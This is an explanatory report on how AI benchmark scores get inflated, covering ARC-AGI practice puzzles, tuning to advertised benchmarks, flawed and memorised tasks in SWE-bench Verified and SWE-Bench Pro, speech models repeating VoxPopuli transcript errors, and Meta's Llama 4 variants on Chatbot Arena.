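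In the foundation's own competitions, teams openly practise on imitation puzzles. The 2025 winner, NVARC, made heavy use of artificially generated puzzles and also trained its model further during the test. It solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in December 2026 and that the best reached 91.25%. Practice was only one reason for high scores. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) attributes a public-leaderboard score of 87.22 to many choices of design, computing and training. A high score on private puzzles shows that a system can solve new puzzles of this kind, but not that it would do as well on an unfamiliar kind of problem.

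### Benchmarks that labs advertise

If labs tune their models to the benchmarks they publicise, those models should look more capable on them than on benchmarks the labs ignore. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, checked this using scores collected by Epoch AI. Google DeepMind, one of the labs whose models they examined, funded the work. The method places models and benchmarks on a single scale:

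score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The S-shaped function *σ* turns the result into a score between 0% and 100%, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope *α* sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. On this scale, frontier models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

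The researchers counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight leading labs had publicly reported a score on it. They used 9 such benchmarks and 10 others, all created since 2024, and estimated each model's capability separately from each group. The two estimates are comparable only if the groups share a benchmark that fixes the scale, so the researchers repeated the analysis with different shared benchmarks. On average, the estimates of model capability were 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks.

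At 0.55 units a year, the 0.12-unit gap is worth about a fifth of a year of progress, or 11 weeks. Ho and colleagues call it a sixth of a year, but that would require progress of 0.72 units a year, which is above their 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. The effect on a score depends on the slope. An extra 0.12 units would raise a score of 50% to 53% with a slope of 1, or to 59% with a slope of 3. The rise to 59% is a relative increase of 18%, close to the lower end of the Dhrystone gain.

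The gap could also be chance. The researchers repeatedly split the benchmarks into two groups at random and recorded how often the gap was at least as large as the real one. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. But 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate effect. If the random gaps roughly follow a bell curve, the average p-value of 0.22 implies that the gap would have had to reach about 0.2 to 0.25 units to be significant. Labs could therefore have gained three months' worth of apparent progress from tuning without this test detecting it.

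Whether a lab advertises a benchmark is also only a rough guide to whether it tuned a model for it, because a lab may report a score on a test it never trained for, or train for one it never reports. The advertised and unadvertised benchmarks also differ in subject matter. Epoch's full list of advertised benchmarks includes several well-known tests of coding and mathematics, while the unadvertised ones include a test based on the video game Factorio. Models might do better on the advertised benchmarks because labs have worked harder on coding than on video games, without targeting any particular benchmark.

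The formula also cannot detect tuning that raises every model's score equally on an advertised benchmark. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the same scores, so it would treat that benchmark as easier and leave its estimates of the models' capabilities unchanged. Recht and colleagues' image tests had the same weakness. The result is still useful evidence against a large, uneven advantage, such as a year of false progress for the models that labs tuned the most.

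### Teaching to the test, or teaching

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard test-task training as misconduct. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers responded by letting everyone do it. The researchers expect competition to push developers to prepare their models in a similar way, and doubt that anyone can reliably detect or prevent this. They would rather give every model the same preparation before comparing scores.

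The ARC Prize Foundation is stricter about its own benchmark. It calls training on imitation puzzles "domain-specific overfitting" and tries to exclude the resulting gains from its official leaderboard. For ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games without instructions, it deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones. It also hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried these on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that such engineering does not carry over to unseen games. However, the researchers had not built the harness around the game that improved, so the example suggests that the benefit carried over unevenly.

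Much of this disagreement arises because the tests are supposed to measure different things. A company that needs an assistant for command-line work benefits when the developer trains it on thousands of command-line tasks, and few people would object that this is teaching to the test. MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge, so points gained through better handling of answer options mean little to someone who will ask questions in ordinary sentences. ARC-AGI is supposed to measure how a system handles unfamiliar problems, and practice undermines that purpose even if the system can solve every new puzzle. The Olympic analogy is weakest here, because a race in Mexico City only has to establish who runs fastest there, while people use benchmark scores to predict performance on other tasks. Whether the training is harmless therefore depends on how far the practice transfers, and whether that is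 further than a compiler trick does.

Equal practice is also mainly useful to researchers. Fine-tuning every model costs money, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that suitable practice material may be expensive or unavailable. If a developer has trained a model on data that nobody else can obtain, an outside tester may be unable to bring rival models up to the same level. And a company that plans to use a model exactly as sold has little reason to cancel out the developer's practice. It needs to know whether that practice covered the work it has in mind, which it can't learn from a public score.

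## Coding and speech models that recall a test's answers

A score alone rarely shows whether a model worked out an answer or had seen it before. The evidence is better when the expected answer contains a detail that the question does not supply, such as an arbitrary name or an obvious mistake, because a model that produces that detail has either guessed it or learned it elsewhere. In 2026 researchers used such details to look for recalled answers, first in the coding tests that AI developers quote most often and then in speech recognition.

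### 500 problems with hidden tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects written in Python. In each case, someone reported a bug or requested a change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the project's programmers then made the fix. A model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. A grading program applies the patch and runs automatic tests that failed before the original fix and should now pass, along with tests that already passed and should still pass. The model never sees these tests, and it gets credit only if its patch passes all of them.

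OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up part of SWE-bench, a larger set from 2023. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 original problems, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly graded. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) noted that nearly half the problems came from one project, the web framework Django, and that engineers had judged about 90% to be less than an hour's work. They estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, but rated the risk of contamination as high because the projects and their fixes were all public.

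By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures. According to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

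Most of the flaws were requirements the model could not have known about. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required incidental details of the original fix. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests failed any patch without a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description did not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features outside the task description. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once and the tests checked all three.

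Of the 138 tasks OpenAI reviewed, 82 (59.4%) were flawed, so at least 16% of the 500-task benchmark was flawed. If the other 418 tasks were sound, a solver without inside knowledge could expect to score at most about 84%. To reach the top score of 80.9% without passing any flawed task, a model would have had to solve 97% of the sound ones. The 84% limit is approximate because a solver might guess a hidden requirement, and because OpenAI did not review the 362 tasks that o3 usually solved, some of which o3 may have passed from memory.

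In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview went well past the limit, scoring 93.9% according to *SWE-bench*, an online summary of the model's technical documentation. If OpenAI's count is right, the model must have passed at least 51 of the 82 flawed tasks.

### The `edit_only` parameter

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the hidden tests required a new parameter (a named setting that a programmer passes to a procedure) called `edit_only`. The task description did not specify it, so an engineer who added the same behaviour under a different name would have failed. GPT-5.2 used the right name, and its written reasoning included the points that `edit_only` had perhaps appeared "around 4.1 or 4.2" and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django's release notes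 list the parameter as new in version 4.1, and OpenAI concluded that the model had learned about the parameter from those notes. A compiler that uses the known length of Dhrystone's string has a similar advantage, because it too relies on a fact that most real jobs would not provide.

The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, which gives a rough idea of how much such knowledge could add to a score. Suppose a model scores 80% but passes 31 tasks only through recall. On a fresh copy with the same proportion of flawed tasks, it would score 73.8%, so the original score would be inflated by about 8%. GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the hidden requirements, which would lower the figure. It may also have recalled fixes to some of the sound tasks, which would raise it.

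Recall can also make up for unfair grading on a flawed task. If GPT-5.2 could have built a working version of the Django change without recalling the answer, the tests would have wrongly failed it for choosing another name, so it deserved the credit it got through recall. Recall is a more serious problem when comparing models, because two that are equally good at fixing bugs could score several points apart if one developer's training data included more Django documentation.

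### Fixes reproduced from memory

OpenAI then looked for memorised tasks in three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It gave another model, GPT-5, the full details of each task and up to 15 turns to get the model under test to reproduce them. GPT-5 could reword its requests and supply the opening words of a reply. Because GPT-5 might give away the answer in its requests, OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest examples for leaks and had people review the ones it published.

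All three models reproduced parts of the benchmark. Given a fragment of one task description, GPT-5.2 wrote out the condition the original programmer added to Django's login code. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word and the four lines of code below it. Given little more than the ID number of another Django task, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the corrected formula for checking usernames.

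The examples leave little doubt that each model saw some of the tasks or their fixes in training. They do not show that any company trained on the benchmark deliberately, since the fixes are part of widely used public code and Django's release notes are useful to anyone who writes Django software. OpenAI's evidence counts for more because OpenAI created the benchmark and found the same problem in its own model.

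How much the exposure raised scores is less clear. OpenAI reported that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but it did not publish the size of that effect or the number of tasks each model could reproduce. Outside evidence suggests that the effect can be large. JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, trained models on the exact tasks in coding tests. The models' scores on those tasks improved dramatically, but the gains often failed to carry over to slightly different tasks in the same code. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study of two older coding tests, in which Riddell, Ni and Cohan found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the questions most and least similar to their training data. Part of that gap may arise because questions that resemble a lot of existing code are probably also easier.

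### How SWE-Bench Pro scores passed 70%

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. Fixes in Pro average 120 lines of code across five files, according to VentureBeat. Most fixes in Verified were 14 lines or fewer. The best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI audited this benchmark too, and in July 2026 it withdrew the recommendation it had made five months earlier. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which the company then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents that could run the code examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which led to 200 tasks being judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers reviewed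 each task, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, which means it passed 587 tasks. By the agents' count, only 531 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105.

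One reason is that some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little of the requested change, so an incomplete fix can pass. The agents reported this problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%, or about 69. Even if the best model passed all of these, it must also have passed at least 26 other broken tasks by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'. It could have inferred some unstated requirements from the conventions of the surrounding code and remembered others. In February, OpenAI had also found contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, but much less often than in Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word.

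Weak tests mislead buyers, but they don't cause the kind of inflation that a fresh copy of the benchmark would reveal. A model whose incomplete fixes pass on SWE-Bench Pro would do just as well on a new benchmark with equally weak tests. Overly strict tests reject good fixes, so the two faults could roughly balance, or leave the score too high or too low.

Noqta (2026) reports that two months before OpenAI's audit, Datacurve, the company behind the DeepSWE test, found that about a third of the SWE-Bench Pro results it sampled had been graded wrongly. Datacurve was promoting its own test as a replacement, and it relied on a language model to decide which patches worked. OpenAI's reviewers have since made Datacurve's conclusion more credible, although they counted broken tasks rather than wrongly graded attempts.

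### Memorisation in the footnotes

Developers kept publishing scores on these tests while acknowledging that their models might have memorised parts of them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gives the new model 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 64.3%. An asterisk on that row of the table refers to a note that, as Ganhotra quotes it, reads "labs have noted evidence of memorization". OpenAI had an interest in raising this doubt, since its model scored lower. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, a blog post about the two launches, points out that OpenAI did not disclose whether GPT-5.5 also showed signs of memorisation.

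When Anthropic launched Opus 4.7, it wrote in a footnote that its checks had flagged some problems in the SWE-bench tests as possibly memorised, and that the model's improvement over Opus 4.6 held without them. It did not identify the problems or give the score without them. Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, 10.9 points above the 53.4% that The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports for Opus 4.6. The footnote supports Anthropic's claim of progress but not the 64.3% itself, because the improvement would still be 10.9 points if memorisation had added 8 points to both models' scores.

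For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each patch with the original fix and estimate the probability that the model under test had memorised it. The Claude model looked for identical code and distinctive comments, and disregarded similarities that any competent programmer would produce. If any of the models appeared to have memorised a problem, Anthropic removed that problem from all their scores. At the main threshold, this removed 8% to 15% of the problems. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6, originally 13.1 points on Verified and 24.4 on Pro, shrank by at most 3.5 points.

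Mythos Preview's pass rate stayed about the same whether or not Anthropic included the flagged problems. In the worst case, where the model would have failed every flagged problem without its memory, these figures imply that its scores were inflated by roughly 9% to 18%. The real effect is probably much smaller, because a strong model could have solved many of those problems anyway, and some may be problems that only another model had memorised. However, weaker models did worse with the flagged problems included, which suggests that these were harder than average and that memory gave Mythos Preview some help. The filter could also miss cases like `edit_only`, where a model remembers one crucial name and writes the rest of the patch itself.

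Ganhotra proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also have to publish how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what precautions they took against leaks and how much uncertainty remains. Any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest would get a separate score. OpenAI's audits fall short of this standard because the company did not release its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone who had a model's result on each task could recalculate its score on the 418 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI did not find flawed.

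Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on a private coding test, up from 68.5% for the previous model. A private test is much less likely to leak, but nobody outside the company can tell whether its tasks are sound. An audit trail would help with faulty tasks and, to a lesser extent, with memorisation. But outsiders still could not inspect the training data, just as SPEC's disclosure rules did not expose the special case in Intel's compiler.

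### Speech models that repeat a transcript's mistakes

Speech recognition offers a cleaner test, because a recording and its official transcript sometimes disagree. A model that writes down what it was given to hear should then differ from the transcript. The usual measure of a speech model is its word error rate:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S* is the number of words the model replaces with others, *D* the number it leaves out, *I* the number it adds, and *N* the number of words in the official transcript. A lower rate is better. If the transcript is wrong, a model that transcribes the speech correctly gets a worse score.

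*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) used such errors and two related methods to examine 11 openly available models in July. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) gave the full results in August. Both teams work at Hume AI, a voice-AI company that was launching its own benchmark and recommends private tests of that kind, so the company stood to gain from showing that public tests were unreliable. However, none of the 11 models was Hume's, and the company released its code and the models' transcripts for others to check.

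The researchers focused on VoxPopuli, a benchmark of European Parliament speeches whose transcripts contain many errors. They ran four fairly accurate models and flagged every place where all four agreed with one another but not with the transcript. This produced 1,113 apparent errors, affecting 40% of the clips and about 3% of the words. Human annotators had independently marked 93% of the errors in the part of the data used to check the method.

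The six models with the best VoxPopuli scores repeated 18% to 30% of these transcript errors. None of the other five repeated more than 10%. In one clip, the speaker opens with "Thank you, Mr President", but the transcript and all six models leave out the thanks. In another, the speaker mentions more than one thousand six hundred amendments. The transcript has "more than 1 amendments", and four of the six models output more than "1" or "one".

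This method could have favored four of the five models that did well, because they also formed the panel that decided what counted as an error and would hardly repeat errors they had flagged themselves. Lebryk and colleagues therefore scored each panel member only on errors that the other three had flagged. OpenAI's Whisper, which was not on the panel, repeated the fewest errors of all. The difference was even clearer when only errors marked by human annotators were counted, with the six models repeating 38% to 52% of them and the rest 7% to 19%.

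The researchers also built a close equivalent of VoxPopuli from Parliament recordings from June 2026, after all the models had finished training. They followed VoxPopuli's original procedure, which produced the same kinds of transcript errors. In a separate experiment, they added eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of each VoxPopuli clip. The table gives the percentage of transcript errors that each model repeated.

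| Model | VoxPopuli | New Parliament recordings | VoxPopuli with conversation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| NVIDIA Canary-Qwen | 23 | 15 | 5 |
| IBM Granite Speech | 21 | 12 | 20 |
| Boson AI Higgs Audio | 21 | 17 | 3 |
| Microsoft Phi-4 Multimodal | 19 | 19 | 5 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Moonshine Streaming | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mistral Voxtral | 4 | 13 | 3 |
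| Moonshot Kimi-Audio | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| OpenAI Whisper | 2 | 7 | 2 |

On VoxPopuli, the six models repeated an average of 22% of the errors, while the other five averaged 5%. On the new recordings, the averages were about 15% and 11%, narrowing the gap from 17 points to 4, though Phi-4 did not improve. The rise among the other five suggests that the new recordings did not perfectly match VoxPopuli, or that the method flagged errors less reliably on them.

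Repeating the test's errors lowers a model's word error rate only slightly, but enough to change a ranking. About 3% of the words in the test's answers are wrong, so a flawless transcriber would have a word error rate of about 3%. A model that repeats 30% of those errors lowers its rate by about 0.9 points, and one that repeats 18% lowers it by about 0.5. The six models had rates of 5.4% to 5.8%, and the others had 6.5% or more, so repeated errors could explain much of the gap between the groups. If a model with a published rate of 5.4% had gained 0.9 points this way, its rate would otherwise have been 6.3%, and the published rate would leave out about one mistake in seven.

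### Silenced numbers and spelling conventions

Transcript errors are specific to VoxPopuli, but researchers can silence a word in any recording. Lebryk and colleagues silenced numbers, which are usually hard to guess from the rest of a sentence, and counted how often speech models wrote them anyway. On LibriSpeech, a benchmark made from audiobooks, some of the top models supplied the exact missing number in 30% to 40% of cases. They were generally worse at this on audiobook recordings made in 2026.

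A model might still guess a number from context, as a person could guess the year in a sentence about a famous event. To allow for this, the researchers measured how much the surrounding sound helped:

lift = [log *p*(number | recording) − log *p*(number | silence)] / number of characters

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the missing number, given the surrounding text and either the rest of the recording or silence. On VoxPopuli, Cohere's model had an average lift of 1.52, which would make the right answer for a four-digit year about 440 times as likely as with silence. When a synthetic voice unconnected with the benchmark read the same sentences, the lift was 0.54, which would make the year only about 9 times as likely. Since the words were the same, the original sound had evidently helped the model find the number. With the synthetic voice, Whisper's lift rose from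 0.70 to 1.01, so synthetic speech is unlikely to have simply been harder to use.

The remaining diagnostic uses words with two accepted spellings. VoxPopuli's transcripts always have "Mr" and LibriSpeech's always have "Mister", while LibriSpeech contains both "any one" and "anyone". For each pair, the researchers measured how often a model matched the transcript for each spelling, and took the lower figure. A model that always writes "Mr" scores 0%, and one that chooses at random scores at most about 50%. Six of the 11 models clearly exceeded 50% on "Mr" and "Mister", and eight did on "any one" and "anyone". Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird report in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* that some models reached about 90%.

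Spelling is the weakest evidence of the three. "Any one" is an older form, so a model could legitimately infer it from the vocabulary of an old book. Matching a transcript's spelling does no harm to someone who wants an accurate record of speech, but it can improve a model's score. The Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech models run by the AI platform Hugging Face, limits this effect by standardising spelling, capitals and punctuation before it compares transcripts.

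### How the models recognise the benchmark

In further experiments with the "Thank you, Mr President" clip, whether models left out the thanks depended on the voice. Six models left it out on the original recording, and five did when the researchers generated the same sentence in an imitation of the speaker's voice. Only Phi-4 did with an imitation of someone who had spoken in Parliament after the models finished training, and none of the 11 models did with a generic voice. The models could evidently transcribe the phrase, but some left it out when the recording sounded like VoxPopuli.

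The last column of the table supports the same conclusion. Adding unrelated conversation cut the share of repeated errors from 30% to 6% for Cohere's model and had a similar effect on four of the other five. Adding more VoxPopuli audio did not. The researchers also reduced repeated errors by 82% to 92% in three of the models, Cohere's and NVIDIA's two, by removing one pattern of activity from a single layer of the network. Those models then scored worse against the official transcripts but made fewer mistakes when measured against corrected transcripts.

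None of this establishes why the models behave this way. Ayllon and colleagues interpreted the July results as evidence of memorisation. A month later, Lebryk and colleagues listed three possible causes without choosing among them: leaked data, memorisation, and the use of benchmark scores to select between versions of a model. In one version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training portion. This overlap does not explain the result, because the suspect models repeated slightly fewer errors for those speakers (22%) than for the others (26%).

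Part of this may have an innocent cause. VoxPopuli's transcripts routinely omit the opening thanks, so a model trained on the official training recordings could pick up the omission without seeing the test. Most of the models with high rates were trained on less than a million hours of speech, compared with 40 million for Qwen's, and one dataset's habits would have more influence in a smaller collection. This would explain a routine omission better than a missing number, which a model would have to recall or infer separately for each clip.

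In May 2026, before the July paper, Hugging Face added private test recordings to its speech recognition leaderboard to discourage tuning (*Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard*). The leaderboard now also has a "Benchmark fitting" tab, which shows how often each model repeats VoxPopuli's errors and how closely it follows each dataset's spelling.

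## Llama 4, Chatbot Arena and the choice of what to report

A developer can improve its published results without training a model on anything that resembles a test. It can try many versions and publish only the best score, or submit a version that its customers never receive. The best-documented examples come from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by popular vote.

### How votes become a ranking

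Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The programmer Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the scores from these votes.

A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model *i* a strength *π* and assumes that

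probability that *i* beats *j* = *π*ᵢ / (*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ)

Chatbot Arena estimates the model strengths that best fit all the votes, then converts them into scores on a scale like chess Elo ratings. Leaving ties aside, a model that leads another by *d* points should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests. That is 64% for a 100-point lead and 53% for a 20-point lead.

The Arena has no fixed questions, so a developer can't simply memorise the answers. It can still learn what visitors like.

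### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, for anyone to download. The launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised Maverick's value for money with an Arena score of 1417, but that score came from "an experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. The Decoder (2025) reported that this version ranked second, or fifth after the Arena adjusted for answer length and formatting. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

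Lambert noticed the substitution within two days. Meta had described the Arena model in its chart as "optimized for conversationality", and Lambert called the results "fake", according to VentureBeat. He thought the Arena version's juvenile, emoji-filled style was damaging the launch, but that the released model was "quite smart". LMArena, the organisation that runs the Arena, then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests. In these, the experimental version tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emojis.

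Meta had not clearly broken a rule. The Arena did not specifically forbid customised models, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the name of its entry, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. But readers were not told that the score did not apply to the model they could download. Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many versions. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena promised to update the policy and added the downloadable version to the Arena.

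At the same time, an anonymous forum post made the more serious accusation that Meta managers had suggested mixing test questions into the later stages of training. The post was supposedly by a Meta researcher, but nobody verified it. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, called the claim "simply not true" and added, "we would never do that". He attributed users' mixed experiences to hosting services that had not yet set the models up properly.

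Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports his explanation that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun added that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI group.

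The remark confirms the substitution and suggests it went beyond the Arena, but it does not contradict Al-Dahle, because using several models is different from training on test questions. LeCun was also not a direct witness. He has said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’* (Ngo, 2026) reports that he had announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to found his own company, and that he criticised Meta's new AI leadership in the same interview.

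Voters liked the experimental version, and new votes would probably have confirmed its high score, so this was not the kind of inflation that a fresh copy of the test reveals. The score misled people because they could not get that version, and the one they could get ranked 30 places lower.

### The best of 27 variants

Meta had tested many other versions before the launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) drew on two million Arena contests and a further sample collected from the site between January and March 2025. It identified 27 unreleased models from Meta, 10 from Google, one from a startup called Reka and none from academic laboratories. It also identified another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they rejected. The paper acknowledges that several of its researchers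 worked for Cohere, which competes on the Arena.

Testing many versions raises the best score even if all of them are equally good. Suppose *N* variants share the same true score *s*, and each measured score contains a random error with standard deviation *σ*. The highest measured score will then average

*s* + *d*(*N*) × *σ*

where *d*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For 27 variants, *d* is 2.0, so the winner looks two standard deviations better than it is.

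The size of *σ* depends on the number of votes. One model that Singh and colleagues tested had a margin of error of about ±21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, *σ* is about 11 points, which corresponds to roughly 1,000 votes between evenly matched models. With 3,000 votes, *σ* falls to about 6 points. The table shows how many points the winner would gain by luck.

| Variants tested | *d*(*N*) | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
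|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

A gain of 22 points would make a model appear to win 53% of contests against an equally good model. This exaggerates its quality only slightly, but it can move the model several places up a crowded leaderboard. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them.

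They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. Nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about twice what chance would typically produce, so Arena voters probably did see a difference in quality between the versions.

The paper's simulations suggest larger gains, but its figures are inconsistent. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 from 20. By the formula above, the first figure requires a standard deviation of 65 points and the second requires 27. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily and that the simulation has nothing to do with real Arena data. LMArena's own analysis puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

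Much of this dispute comes down to whether the variants are equally good. The Decoder reports the counterargument that they often differ in capability, which makes a simulation with identical variants unrealistic. If their true scores also vary, with standard deviation *τ*, the winner's expected lead over the average variant has two parts:

- real part: *d*(*N*) × *τ*² / √(*σ*² + *τ*²)
- false part: *d*(*N*) × *σ*² / √(*σ*² + *τ*²)

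With 27 variants, *σ* = 11 and *τ* = 20, the winner scores 46 points above the average variant, of which 35 are real and 11 are luck. Larger differences between the variants increase the benefit of testing many of them but reduce the part due to luck. This supports LMArena's argument that it is good to help developers find their best model. But it doesn't make the competition fair if some developers test 27 versions and others test one. A "real" gain also means only that Arena voters prefer the winner, possibly because it uses emoticons.

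LMArena also argues that the points a model gained by luck disappear as new visitors vote. If a model enters the leaderboard with 1,000 votes and 22 points from luck, another 2,000 votes would reduce those 22 points to about 7. But developers advertise their scores at launch, when luck affects them most, and Meta did the same. Even at launch, 22 points would be unlikely to explain a fall from second place to 32nd, so most of the difference between the two versions of Maverick was probably real.

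### What the Arena's operators conceded and disputed

LMArena denied that it had favoured large companies. It wrote that any developer could test as many public and private versions as the system had room for, and that large labs submitted more models because they made more. By its count, it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, including image models, since January 2025, which was two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues had counted only four from Cohere by March, all of them for the study, and wrote that the company had never tested privately before.

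LMArena also denied that the policy was secret, pointing out that it had published rules for unreleased models in March 2024. It promised that a future version would state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, so a smaller developer could have read the old rules without realising that this was allowed. LMArena added that it had always published scores only for publicly available models, though the experimental Maverick was evidently an exception.

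LMArena replied that the two scores for the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and complained that the researchers had left those margins out. The paper now includes them. The difference between the scores was consistent with chance, but a developer can still exploit chance differences by publishing only the higher score.

LMArena accepted part of the criticism. It said it would mark a released model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. It would also show more clearly which models it had retired. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, while the site's code listed only 47 as retired. They wanted LMArena to go further by publishing every private score permanently and limiting each developer to, for example, three variants at a time.

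### Access to voters' questions

Each contest also gives a developer a question from a real user, which it can study or use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% combined. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with a high of 3.3% for Reka. LMArena said it shows the best models more often because users want to talk to them.

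LMArena also disputed a claim that open models had received only 8.8% of the data, and put their share at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about the definition of "open". The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and counts open-weight models such as Llama separately. The two groups together received 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

Old Arena questions are useful to developers because some are asked again. Of the questions Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. To find out how much a developer could gain from such data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Each copy received the same amount of training but a different share of Arena conversations, with other material, including mathematics and code, making up the rest. A GPT-4o model then compared their answers with those of Llama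 3.1 8B Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users.

| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. On the Arena's scale, a model that wins 23.5% of contests is about 205 points behind its opponent, and one that wins 49.9% is about level. If human voters agreed with GPT-4o, the extra data would add about 200 points, many times more than the gain from luck in testing 27 variants.

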